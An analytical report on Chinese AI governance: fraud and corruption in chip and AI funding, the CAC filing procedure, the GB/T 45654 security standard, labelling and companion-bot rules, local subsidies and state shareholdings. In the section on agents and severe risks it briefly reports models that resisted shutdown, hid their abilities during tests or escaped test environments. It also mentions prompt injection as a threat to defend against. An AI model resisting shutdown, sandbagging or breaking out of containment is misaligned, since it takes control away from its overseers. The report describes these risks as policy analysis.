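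Corruption is also a risk at private fund managers and state investment banks. A court sentenced Liang Guozhong, a former chairman of a fund business at the investment bank CICC, to seven years in prison for taking more than 40 million yuan in kickbacks. Caixin (2025) reported that Han Tao, a former executive at another CICC fund business, is serving ten years for bribery and related crimes. Neither case has a reported link to AI.

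### Tsinghua Unigroup

Tsinghua Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, defrauded the state, but his crimes explain very little of the company's collapse. Unigroup was a chip conglomerate owned by Tsinghua University and an investment company that Zhao controlled. Its assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, as it bought mobile-chip designers, the French company Linxens and a majority stake in the network equipment maker H3C.

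Zhao paid for much of this with short-term debt. A chip business may take ten years to earn back its investment, but many of Unigroup's debts came due much sooner, so the group had to keep borrowing to repay its lenders. They kept lending as long as they believed that Tsinghua University, and behind it the state, would rescue the company. Tsinghua began withdrawing in 2018. Unigroup could not sell new bonds from March 2019, and it defaulted in November 2020. Notebookcheck puts its debts at about $31 billion, or roughly 200 billion yuan.

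The thefts were mostly in property. Qin (2025), in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*, gives the court's findings:

| What Zhao did | Cost, in million yuan |
|---|---|
| Let an associate's companies buy real estate cheaply that Unigroup should have bought | Over 470 |
| Gave associates profitable business, or overpaid them for managing construction | Over 890 |
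| Had a listed company lease projects to an associate for too little | Over 46 |

The total is about 1.4 billion yuan, less than 1% of what Unigroup owed, so the company would almost certainly have defaulted even if Zhao had stolen nothing.

On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced the former chair of Tsinghua Unigroup to death with a two-year reprieve and confiscated his personal property. He will serve life in prison unless he commits another crime during those two years, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*.

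The state did not lose everything it had put into Unigroup. A court-led restructuring gave the group to a new consortium supported by state-backed funds, and the university lost its stake. The group's chip businesses kept operating, including UNISOC, the largest independent designer of mobile-phone chips in mainland China.

### How much do chip cases tell us about AI?

The chip cases are a good guide to corruption in funds and data centres, but a poor guide to fraud by AI software companies.

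A manager who directs state money to AI developers can take bribes for it, just as one who directs it to chipmakers can. The Big Fund and the national AI fund share some of the same money. Like chip factories, data centres need land, construction and expensive equipment, and Zhao's associates made their money from buildings.

Software is different because investors can test it. HSMC's promoters could talk about 7-nanometre chips for two years before anyone expected to see one. A city considering a language model can ask an engineer to try it the same day and compare it with free models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. An official might still fail to notice that a start-up has put its own name on someone else's model, but this is much easier to detect than a fake chip factory.

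The sums are smaller too. Government funds invested an average of about $19 million in each AI firm in Beraja and colleagues' data, so one swindler would struggle to steal billions. Fraud in AI software is therefore more likely to consist of many small false claims, which newspapers and prosecutors could easily overlook.

### False claims for vouchers

Computing vouchers are open to this kind of small fraud because officials have trouble checking how a company used its computing power. *当算力变成消费券* warns that online checks do not yet cover all computing use, which leaves a loophole for companies that invent usage data. It adds that government audits in several places have flagged the risk that a company could register in a city where it does no real business and inflate its token use to collect the subsidy. The article names no company that has done so and cites no court case.

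Registering in a generous city may be subsidy-seeking within the rules, depending on the city's conditions. Inventing the usage is fraud.

With a 30% refund, a company can't make money just by wasting computing power, because it still pays the other 70%. It needs a supplier who will cheat with it. Suppose the company pays a data centre 1 million yuan and claims 300,000 back from the city. If the data centre secretly returns 900,000 yuan, the company gains 200,000 and the data centre keeps 100,000. A half-empty data centre would be the best partner, because its chips might otherwise have earned nothing.

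Shanghai's ban on ownership ties and its demand for computer logs make this kind of fraud harder. But two unrelated firms can still make a secret deal, and running a pointless task still produces genuine logs. An auditor would need to trace the payments or ask what the computing was for.

### Data centres built for the land

The more common abuse of data centres may have been legal. Tom's Hardware, summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes companies that used AI data centres to qualify for cheap land or subsidised green electricity. Some sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit. Others obtained loans and tax breaks and left the buildings unused.

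Most of this was probably subsidy-seeking within the rules. If a city offers cheap land to anyone who builds a data centre but doesn't require the centre to have customers, a developer can take the land without deceiving anybody. Reselling electricity reserved for AI is more likely to break a contract, and it becomes fraud if the company lied about how it would use the electricity to get the lower price. The same reporting describes middlemen who exaggerated forecasts to win subsidies. Those forecasts could have been lies or foolish optimism, since many honest people also greatly overestimated demand in 2023.

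Tom's Hardware names none of these companies and reports no prosecutions. Its account relies on industry insiders, who may know the business well but may also want to blame others for its failures. The account is good evidence that the subsidies invited abuse, but it gives little indication of the extent.

### The 3.69 billion yuan contract

Regulators punished Hainan Huatie, a listed company, for misleading its shareholders about a huge computing contract. Nobody has accused it of using the contract to defraud a subsidy scheme, so the case does not count as a loss of state money.

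In March 2025 a subsidiary of Hainan Huatie signed a five-year agreement to supply computing services to a company in Hangzhou, with an expected value of 3.69 billion yuan. Hainan Huatie's shares rose by the daily limit three days in a row. But the customer had not promised to buy anything. It could choose when to place orders, and it owed nothing if its own clients pulled out. The parties twice postponed delivery without telling investors. On 30 September Hainan Huatie announced that the agreement was over because no purchase orders had arrived, and its shares fell sharply.

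中国新闻周刊 reports that the securities regulator in Zhejiang fined the company 3 million yuan for failing to disclose the changes, and fined three of its executives a total of 2.2 million yuan. Together, the fines equal about 0.14% of the contract's advertised value.

A developer could still mislead the state by using an agreement like this one to meet the NDRC's requirement for a signed buyer without having a real customer. Officials should ask what the buyer must pay if it never uses the centre.

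More than 70 listed companies, including makers of toys and traditional medicine, announced computing investments in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Some of the companies kept their customers' names secret, which makes it harder for investors and officials to check whether those customers can pay.

### How much has the state lost?

Nobody can estimate the total reliably. Known cases reveal only what investigators chose to look for and managed to prove, and the delay is often long:

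| Person convicted | Years of the offences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao Weiguo, Tsinghua Unigroup | 2014–2021 | 2025 |
| Wang Qiaoquan, Xuzhou official | 2011–2022 | 2023 |
| Wang Jianjun, securities regulator | 2005–2019 | 2026 |
| Yang Youlin, Nanjing development zone | 1993–2023 | 2026 |

The last two cases have no reported link to AI. A court sentenced Yang to death for taking more than 2.21 billion yuan in bribes over three decades, according to Caixin's *Former Nanjing Official Sentenced to Death* (2026). Wang Jianjun, a former vice-chairman of the national securities regulator, received a life sentence for taking bribes worth 93.4 million yuan, some of them for helping companies list.

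Everyone in the table committed crimes for years before a court convicted them. The data-centre boom began only in 2023, and Shanghai's vouchers in 2025. If AI crimes take as long to reach a verdict, most from the boom years would still be undiscovered or awaiting trial. The shortage of proven AI cases in late 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the industry is free of fraud and corruption.

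Political priorities also affect who gets caught. Zhao's offences began in 2014, but the authorities did not detain him until July 2022, the same month they announced investigations of Lu and Ding. A campaign against corruption in the chip industry would explain the timing, but investigators may also have followed evidence from one suspect to the next, and Unigroup's default had already given them good reason to examine its accounts. Theft by the chairman of a company that is still making money may go unnoticed.

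The discipline commission's targets for 2026 include finance, state-owned enterprises, development zones and public tendering, according to Xinhua's *Former deputy chief of China's securities regulator sentenced to life imprisonment* (2026). The list doesn't name AI, but many AI projects involve a development zone or a state-owned company, so investigations that began with something else may uncover more AI cases. If so, a sudden increase would be better evidence of where investigators had been looking than of growing corruption among AI officials.

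Convictions are also imperfect evidence, because Chinese courts acquit almost nobody and outsiders rarely see enough of the evidence to check the amounts stated in a verdict.

Even with accurate sums, estimating the total would require knowing what share of the crime investigators find. Zhao's 1.4 billion yuan would imply total losses of about 2.8 billion if investigators had uncovered half of all thefts like his, or 28 billion if they had uncovered a twentieth.

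Random checks could produce a much better estimate, at least for vouchers. Shanghai could pick 200 claims at random and have auditors trace every payment and interview the engineers who supposedly used the chips. If the auditors found six false claims and missed none, the true share of false claims would probably lie between about 1% and 6%. The city could then compare the cost of stricter checks with the money they would save.

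## What safety and content rules must AI companies meet?

Before launching a public chatbot in China, a company must file its algorithm, assess the service's security and complete the CAC's filing procedure for generative AI. After the launch, it must label what the chatbot generates, and extra rules apply if the chatbot acts as a companion. As of early December 2026, China had no general AI law, and its guidance on the most severe risks, such as losing control of an AI system, was not binding.

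### Which services have to file?

The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other authorities issued in July 2023 after softening an earlier draft. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* describes them as China's first administrative regulation specifically on generative AI.

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A bank that builds a chatbot only for its own staff is exempt, and so is a university that develops a model for research, as long as the public can't use it.

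Services offered to the public have to file if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The phrase comes from older rules for internet platforms where people could spread opinions or organise. A tool that only sharpens photographs might not meet this description, but a chatbot that answers questions on any subject almost certainly does.

The rules are less clear for a developer that only publishes a model for others to download. The national standard on generative AI security defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programming interface, and a downloadable file is neither kind of interface. The ordinary rules apply once the developer also runs a public chatbot on the model, as DeepSeek does.

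### From algorithm filing to launch

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

An AI company must file its algorithm in an online registry, giving its name, the algorithm's purpose and a self-assessment. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces this registry to a March 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote because personalised feeds could push aside officially approved news. The regulation gives companies ten working days after launch to file, so they are disclosing the algorithm rather than asking permission to use it.

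The start-up must also carry out a security assessment, either itself or through an outside firm. The assessment covers the training data, the chatbot's answers and safeguards such as a way for users to complain.

The start-up must then get its generative AI filing approved by the CAC before it can launch the chatbot. For a public chatbot, this filing works much like a licence. The start-up applies to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province, typically with its assessment report, user agreement, rules for annotating training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and can try out the chatbot before passing the case to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and issues a filing number.

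Hangzhou's leaders may want the start-up to launch quickly, and some cities pay companies a cash award for completing the filing. But local governments can't legally waive the filing. Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies* that local regulations are invalid if they contradict national ones.

### Building on someone else's model

A company can use a lighter procedure, called registration, if its service directly calls a model that has already completed the filing. For example, a law firm could register a legal-advice chatbot that calls Alibaba's filed model. The local cyberspace office handles registration. A company that substantially retrains the model probably can't use this procedure, because the CAC hasn't assessed the retrained version.

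By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications or features had registered, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each service must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

Registrations have grown much faster than filings in recent months. The earlier figures in this table come from two 2026 articles by 第一财经, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*.

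| Period in 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

Companies may be launching many more applications on top of existing models, which AI Plus is supposed to encourage. Stricter enforcement could also have pushed companies to register older applications. The notices count only successes, so they don't show how many applicants failed or gave up.

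### The 31 risks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gives the most detailed account of what a chatbot has to pass. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Research institutes, police researchers and companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. To test for them, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer. The standard gives a minimum for each risk, and adding these up shows which groups get the most attention:

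| Group | Risks | Test questions | Keywords | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 | 180 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 100 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health | 7 | 140 | No minimum | No minimum |
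| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine | 2 | 40 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Sum of the minimums | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 | 340 |

How much of this is political depends on which risks we count. Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism. They make up about 13% of the test questions in the table and 24% of the keywords. The whole group makes up 35% of the questions and 64% of the keywords, but it also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information, which many other countries restrict too.

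The true political share could be much higher or lower. Companies decide what the other 870 test questions and 7,500 keywords cover, and a cautious company might devote most of them to politics.

A company has to prepare another 500 questions that its chatbot should answer, including some on China's political system, history and revolutionary martyrs. It therefore can't pass the assessment by making the chatbot refuse to discuss China. The chatbot's answers also have to be acceptable.

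### What counts as a pass?

The company has to check its training data first. It samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This term covers the first four groups of risks, so it includes copyright violations as well as banned political content. The company then filters all the data and tests both the data and the finished model:

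| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
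| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Chongqing's AI plan has only two binding targets, and they match the national 5% limit for training data and 90% pass mark for answers. The city seems to have copied these national thresholds, which would explain why it was willing to make them binding.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the answers together, so the test is much stricter about some risks than others. Suppose a company's question bank has exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these, and a chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all ten would lose only one percentage point. But about 200 of the sampled questions would concern socialist core values, even if the company included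 only the minimum, and a chatbot that failed all of those would fail the test.

Companies also write their own test questions. The standard suggests improving a model by training it on a bank of risky test questions and then retesting it. If the company reuses those questions in its final assessment, a score of 95% may partly reflect memorised answers. The standard helps prevent this by calling for new questions at least once a month, and officials can ask their own questions before approving the filing.

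The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, and most of the sample sizes are in an appendix "for reference". But the standard is meant to support the filing procedure, so a company that ignored it would be taking a large risk. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they update their models.

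### Labels on AI content

Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to add two labels to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One is a visible or audible notice that AI made the content, and the other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. China's January 2023 rules on deepfakes already required some labels, but the new measures are more detailed and come with a mandatory technical standard.

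Suppose someone uses the Hangzhou chatbot to make a picture of a flooded street and posts it on social media. The chatbot has to mark the picture and add the hidden label. The platform then has to check for that label and warn viewers that AI made the picture. If the user posts a screenshot instead, the hidden label disappears, and the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection software. The rules should therefore work much better against careless users than against people determined to deceive.

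### Companion chatbots

The CAC and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI companions on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The rules apply only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", so tutoring bots and office assistants are exempt.

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the research organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares the final rules with the December 2025 draft. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final version requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company with millions of users can meet this requirement more easily, but a suicidal user could be left talking to an AI.

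Protections for children became stronger. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They also need a parent's consent before providing companion services to anyone under 14, and they must offer different modes for different age groups.

The CAC's latest notice lists one human-like companion service among the 133 new filings in September and October. Popular chatbots can easily become companions even if they aren't advertised that way, so regulators may find it hard to decide which of the other filings belong in this category.

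### Ethics reviews and the Cybersecurity Law

The start-up's duties can begin well before it has a chatbot to file. On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics, which require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. Companies can pay a service centre to do the reviews, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of one project. MIIT's think tank CAICT is helping to write the supporting standards and may open its own review centre. Those standards will matter a lot, since a committee of the company's own employees has little reason to stop a profitable project.

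The Cybersecurity Law has covered AI explicitly since amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. A new clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks, so it adds no requirements for the Hangzhou start-up. AI Safety in China saw the clause as a sign of continued political attention to AI. The amended law's higher fines matter more to companies. The maximum fine for failing to stop banned content rose from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases.

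### Agents and severe risks

A company could pass the national standard without testing whether its model resists being shut down or deceives its evaluators, because none of the 31 risks listed in the standard covers such behaviour. The list also does not name helping someone make a biological weapon, although that could fall under terrorism or national security.

Chinese officials do take these risks seriously in their guidance. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 updates every September under the CAC's direction. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that these updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI safety. Version 2.0, from September 2025, classified risks in more detail and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI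 Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. It warns that AI could improve itself faster than people can predict or control. It also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

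The framework is not mandatory, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring its advice on deceptive models. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. It may therefore still influence what officials ask for during a filing.

Public documents show no binding regulation specific to AI agents, but public agents built on generative AI must still follow the ordinary rules on filing and content. AI Safety in China describes a spring 2026 report by the standards committee TC260 that identifies 11 threats from agents, mostly near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The committee proposed eight new standards and prioritised six for the next one to two years. Officials also issued opinions in 2026 on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents.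 Cowhig's *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026) reproduces these opinions. Documents of this type mainly set policy for officials to carry out.

Chinese regulators may soon have better safety tests for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that authorities had started building a safety benchmark, with concerns including data leaks and false answers. Companies would find it harder to game a benchmark that officials run than one for which companies write the questions.

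### What is binding in December 2026?

Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that China had no national law devoted to AI, though officials planned to speed up work on a comprehensive one. Three groups of legal scholars had proposed their own versions by April. In the same month, two articles in state media argued against passing a unified law yet, partly because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. The rules for companies are therefore spread across many documents with different legal force:

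| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm regulation | In force March 2022 | Binding |
| Deepfake rules | In force January 2023 | Binding |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Binding, with a mandatory standard |
| Generative AI security standard | In force November 2025 | Recommended, but supports the filing procedure |
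| Cybersecurity Law amendments | In force January 2026 | Binding, though the AI clause mainly directs the state |
| AI ethics measures | Issued April 2026 | Require companies to set up review committees |
| Companion rules | In force July 2026 | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued September 2026 | Guidance |

Companies have also made voluntary promises. In July 2025, CAICT and other institutions released a set of AI safety commitments for companies to sign. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that these had been expanded to cover the risks of the most advanced AI. In July 2026, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest, noted a similar pact on how agents handle personal information. Companies that break these promises may lose some trust, but the promises themselves carry no fines.

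People harmed by AI can also sue. According to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026), the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance in September 2026 on civil liability for deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by AI. The court based the guidance on existing laws, including the Civil Code, so victims don't have to wait for an AI law.

### Penalties

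Under the Interim Measures, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix a problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. In an early case from 2024, an AI writing website produced banned content, and a district cyberspace office in Chongqing warned its operator and suspended the writing tool for 15 days.

Enforcement has since become much broader. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that enforcement intensified again in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular industries. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC's targets that year included the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng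 AI, both penalised for breaking the labelling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so even the largest companies are not exempt.

Labels probably come up so often in these cases because an inspector can see in seconds that a video has none, while checking whether a company honestly tested its training data could take weeks. The published penalties are therefore a better guide to which violations are easy to spot than to which are most common or most harmful.

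Even the maximum fine of 10 million yuan would be trivial for a company as large as ByteDance. Suspension is a more serious threat, especially for a start-up, because its users can switch to any of more than a thousand other approved services while its chatbot is offline.

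## How do subsidies and state stakes affect compliance?

Local subsidies and government contracts give AI companies extra reasons to complete the CAC's filing procedure. But they may not make AI services much safer, because most local governments pay companies for completing the filing, regardless of how well the service did in its tests. State shareholders can influence some companies from the inside, but there is almost no public evidence of how they use that influence to affect safety or content.

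### Cash for a filing

Some local governments pay AI companies to do what the law already requires. Chongqing's economy and informatization commission and four other city departments offer 500,000 yuan to a company that completes its first generative AI filing. The policy runs from December 2025 to the end of 2027.

Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, pays up to 1 million yuan for a company's first generative AI filing and up to 200,000 yuan for an algorithm filing. A company that qualifies for both gets the higher award minus anything it has already received for the other, according to the rules as reprinted by the technology news site Laoyaoba. For example, a company that has already received 200,000 yuan for its algorithm filing would get up to 800,000 more for its generative AI filing.

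Elsewhere, a filing gives access to other subsidies. Draft measures from March 2025 in Zhuhai, a city next to Macao, would raise the maximum refund on computing power from 50% to 60% for companies with a filing. Jiangsu province reserves its "model vouchers" for organisations whose generative AI service has completed the national filing. Xinhua Daily (2026), a Jiangsu newspaper, reports that these vouchers cover 30% of an organisation's research and development spending, up to 1 million yuan. The province ranks applicants by score and pays them in that order until the money runs out.

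Suppose a start-up spends 6 million yuan a year on research and development, including 4 million on renting computing power. Testing its model and preparing the application cost it another 400,000. The filing could then bring in these amounts:

| Place | What the filing earns | Maximum for this start-up, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Haizhu district, Guangzhou | One-off award | 1 million |
| Jiangsu | Model voucher | 1 million |
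| Chongqing | One-off award | 500,000 |
| Zhuhai (draft) | Extra 10% refund on computing power | 400,000 a year |
| Shangcheng district, Hangzhou (draft) | One-off award based on testing and related costs, up to 500,000 | 400,000 |

In Haizhu, the award could exceed the start-up's filing costs by 600,000 yuan. The start-up could also claim back half of what it spends on optimising its model, up to 1.5 million yuan a year. If 2 million yuan of its computing bill counted, it would get back 1 million a year, as much as the award. However, an algorithm filing is enough to qualify for this second subsidy, so the start-up wouldn't need the harder generative AI filing.

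### Safer services or more filings?

A company that was already going to launch a public chatbot has to file with or without an award, so the money doesn't affect whether it files. The award matters more to a small company that can't afford the testing or would otherwise have launched illegally. If the money persuades that company to file, someone will at least check its training data and its chatbot's answers.

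The awards do little to encourage better testing. Chongqing pays a company 500,000 yuan whether its chatbot only just passed or gave almost no bad answers. Neither Chongqing nor Haizhu makes the award depend on how the service behaves after launch. Haizhu requires a record free of major safety accidents for some of its rent and growth subsidies, so it could easily have added a similar condition to this award.

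Shangcheng's draft is better designed because a company that spends more on testing can get more back, up to the limit. But the district would still pay whether or not the tests found anything, and some of the money would probably go to consultants who specialise in filings.

Governments can also pay for testing that many companies can use. A draft policy for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, would support shared platforms that evaluate models and work on safety and ethics. Unlike an award for a first filing, these platforms could help a company whose chatbot has been online for two years.

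Officials have their own reason to prefer filings, because filings are easy to count. A January 2026 Huanqiu review of provincial government reports listed Beijing's lead in filed models among the year's AI achievements, next to Zhejiang's 680 billion yuan in AI revenue, although filing is a safety procedure.

National figures suggest the awards are not the main reason companies file. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives 48 new filings and 46 new registrations for January and February 2026. Both figures had risen by the autumn, but registrations, which none of the policies in the table pays for, grew much faster. This comparison is rough because the Spring Festival holiday probably lowered the January and February figures and many other things changed during the year.

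### Paying customers to choose filed models

Beijing and Xiamen instead subsidize customers, and only for using models that have a filing. Beijing's 2024 application guide for model vouchers offers companies, schools and hospitals up to 5 million yuan a year towards using another company's model. Xiamen refunds companies up to 30% of the cost of filed models they buy to develop AI agents or provide model services, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year.

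Subsidizing buyers of filed models probably gives developers a stronger reason to file than a one-off award does. A Beijing hospital that spends 1 million yuan on access to a filed model could get 500,000 yuan back, so a developer without a filing would have to charge half as much to match that price.

Beijing's vouchers also encourage developers to file models for uses that the law exempts, such as a model that a hospital installs on its own computers for its own staff. Beijing subsidises up to 20% of the cost of such private installations, but only if the model has been filed. A developer that sells only to businesses therefore has a reason to go through an assessment it could legally skip. The hospital might still retrain the model after installing it, and nobody would have assessed the new version.

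In its 2026 call for voucher applications, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization requires applicants for model vouchers to sign a pledge to obey laws on copyright, data security and personal information, and not to use the model in ways that endanger national security. They also agree to return the subsidy if later inspections find violations. The call doesn't ask for a filing. The pledge mostly repeats existing law, but taking back a subsidy might be easier for the commission than imposing a fine would be for another agency.

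### When the regulator helps write the subsidies

Local cyberspace offices, which handle the first stage of filing, have also helped write subsidy policies. In October 2023, Shanghai's office was one of five bodies that issued *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), a support package for large models that included subsidies for building and renting computing power. Jiangsu's provincial cyberspace office helped issue the province's vouchers in October 2026. Shangcheng's draft gives the district cyberspace office shared responsibility for a support package that includes the filing award. The roles were more separate in Chongqing, where the cyberspace office did not sign the policy containing the award.

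These offices also help companies file. In its 2023 measures, Shanghai promised regular contact with companies that need to file and more guidance on how to comply. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's cyberspace office gives companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months. By late February 2026, companies in Beijing had completed 216 filings, more than anywhere else in China.

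Industry officials also help companies comply. Guangzhou's industry bureau, whose job is to promote local companies, has written a guide to the CAC's procedure that lists the documents to prepare and gives a telephone number for questions.

Much of this advice is useful, since a start-up with no lawyer could easily misunderstand the rules. Drug regulators in many countries also advise companies before they apply for approval, and few people think companies should have to guess what their regulator wants.

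The conflict of interest arises because the same office attracts companies, coaches them and judges them. An official who has spent weeks helping a start-up with its application may not want to reject it, particularly if the city boasts about its number of filings. Beijing's shorter filing time could mean that applications have improved, that the office has hired more staff, or that reviewers have become more lenient. The share of applications that fail would help show which, but neither Beijing nor the national CAC appears to publish it.

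The national CAC's final review limits the damage a lenient local office can do. According to Guangzhou's guide, national officials check the documents again and do their own technical assessment. A provincial office that passed weak applications would risk having them sent back.

Registration, which stays with the local office, has weaker safeguards. Under the Guangzhou guide, applicants don't have to submit a security assessment report, so the conflict of interest is probably worse there. The conflict could continue after launch, since local offices also enforce the rules. A district that has just paid 1 million yuan for a chatbot's filing would look foolish if it took the chatbot offline a month later.

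### A regulator with shares

The CAC also controls the China Internet Investment Fund. Cheng and Lim (2025) report in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that this fund has bought small stakes in companies with a lot of data, including subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. The CAC can therefore regulate an AI service while a fund it controls owns part of the business.

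Some of these stakes are "golden shares", which give a small shareholder special rights. A state investor with a 1% golden share may be able to veto certain decisions, such as a major investment or the choice of a senior executive, even if the other owners support them, and often gets access to the board. The Communist Party first proposed such shares in 2013 for state media companies that were being reorganised, calling them "special management shares". State investors later began using them in private technology companies.

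Some of the fund's investments are not golden shares. For example, it was one of several investors in the robot maker Unitree, and Wang mentions no special rights in her account of that deal.

A board seat could improve compliance. A state director might hear about a risky product months before launch and insist on more tests, whereas an outside inspector would see only the finished service. The seat could also make the CAC more lenient, because a penalty would embarrass a director who had approved the product. Financial loss is a less likely reason for leniency. If the fund owned 1% of a subsidiary worth 10 billion yuan, and a suspension cut the subsidiary's value by 5%, the fund would lose only 5 million yuan.

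Neither effect is well supported. Cheng and Lim describe the rights attached to golden shares but give no example of a state director vetoing anything, stopping an unsafe product or winning a lighter penalty for a company. They argue that managers adjust their plans in advance because they know what officials want. This is plausible and would explain why vetoes are hard to find, but vetoes would be just as hard to find if the shares made no difference.

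More is publicly known about larger minority stakes. The state-owned China Mobile invested in the speech-recognition company iFlytek and held about 12% by 2021. It nominates a member of iFlytek's board and of the strategy committee that advises on research priorities and major investments. In return, China Mobile promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. China Mobile is also among DeepSeek's new investors, but no comparable terms seem to be public for that deal.

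The chairman of a state-owned investment company sits on the strategy and investment committee of Ping An, an insurance and technology group. Ping An reported that it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions in 2024, which Cheng and Lim treat as a sign of the committee's influence. This alone isn't evidence of state influence, because the report doesn't show which suggestions came from the state-owned company's chairman or whether anyone disagreed with them.

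### Selling AI to the government

A filing is also becoming a condition for selling AI to the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the NDRC, say that government departments should adopt only filed, market-tested models for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. Departments may train their own models for specialised work such as law enforcement. The guidelines are, by their own description, a "basic reference", so they are closer to strong advice than to law.

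The guidelines add safety duties beyond filing. Departments should warn users about a model's limitations, label its output and record where its data came from. They should also defend it against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. For services to the public, they need a system for reviewing the answers. This makes sense because the filing test concentrates on banned content, so a chatbot could pass it and still give a pensioner the wrong application date.

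Counties should, in principle, use the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own. This should help compliance, since a province can check one model more carefully than 100 counties can each check their own. Sharing a model also makes it harder for a county leader to buy an unnecessary one from a favoured local company. However, fewer developers will win government business, and a fault in the chosen model will affect the whole province.

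Individual contracts can be much stricter than the general rules. Cheng and Lim examined a 2024 contract under which Huawei provides cloud services to the government of Sichuan province. Huawei has to return all project information at the end and destroy every copy. If the contract were worth 20 million yuan, the penalties would be:

| Breach | Penalty, in yuan |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on lawful data processing | 4 million (20% of the contract) |
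| Failing to protect, return or destroy data as agreed | 6 million (30%) |
| Failing to report a major security incident promptly | Refund of all payments received, plus 4 million |

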